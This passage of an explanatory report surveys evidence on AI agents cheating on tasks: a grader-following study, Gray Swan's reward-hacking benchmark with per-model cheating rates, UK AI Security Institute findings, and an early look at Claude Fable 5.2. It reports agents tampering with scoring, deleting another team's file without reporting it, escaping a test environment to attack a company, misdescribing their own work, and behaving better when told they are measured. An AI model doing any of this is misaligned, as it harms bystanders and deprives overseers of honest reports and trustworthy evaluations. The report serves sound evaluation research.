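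These checkpoints came from one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results describe the effects of that stage of training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. The comparison between the two copies is an experiment on the effect of beliefs, but the comparison between early and late checkpoints has no control, such as a run of the same length with a different reward. A second experiment partly fills this gap by comparing OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

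These results suggest that adding a neglected objective to the reward may work well wherever the model expects a check, since a model that follows the grader will pursue honesty if it believes the grader rewards honesty. The same model may drop the objective where it expects no check, or expects the check to reward something else. It could also do well on an honesty evaluation for the wrong reason. In some of the researchers' transcripts, models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they thought graders would reward that.

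### Falling rates of cheating

In early December 2026, news sites reported that the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December.

The benchmark for reward hacking gives agents 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

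| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

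The seven models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Small differences between models mean little, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5, a 95% confidence interval or something similar, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also did much better than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on the same test. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

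Other evidence points the same way. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all cheated on its cybersecurity tasks, each in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). CyberScoop quotes the institute as finding that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic workplace tests. The institute's percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks differ, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.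 Even so, the improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark is probably real.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. A low score therefore suggests that good behaviour carries over to new tasks. But the improvement is in something developers now look for, since cheating on tasks has been a well-known problem for years and companies have strong reasons to train against it. The benchmark does not measure whether code is easy to maintain or whether a research idea is any good. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, and a model's result on one benchmark does little to predict its result on the other.

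An early look at Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model may improve on a tested behaviour without improving on a closely related one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of tasks that tempt agents to cheat, the model cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it seemed to make false claims about its work, and to exploit weak graders, about as often as Opus 5.5. In some runs, it gave a misleading description of the numbers in its own program, which at first made the cheating look like a grader error.

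The same post reports a test of whether the model behaves better when told that it is being measured. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra line, so the improvement does not depend entirely on being told. But a model that reacts this strongly to being told may behave better on a benchmark than at work. The post describes a couple of days' research, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

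None of these tests shows why cheating fell. Developers may have closed loopholes in their training tasks, penalized cheating directly, or taught principles that carried over, as in Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice. The models may also have become better at recognizing tests. These explanations lead to different predictions about behaviour that nobody checks, but public scores fit all of them. Real sessions could help distinguish them. If severe overselling became as rare in a collection like SWE-chat as cheating now is on the benchmark, with similar users and tasks, better test recognition would be an unlikely explanation.
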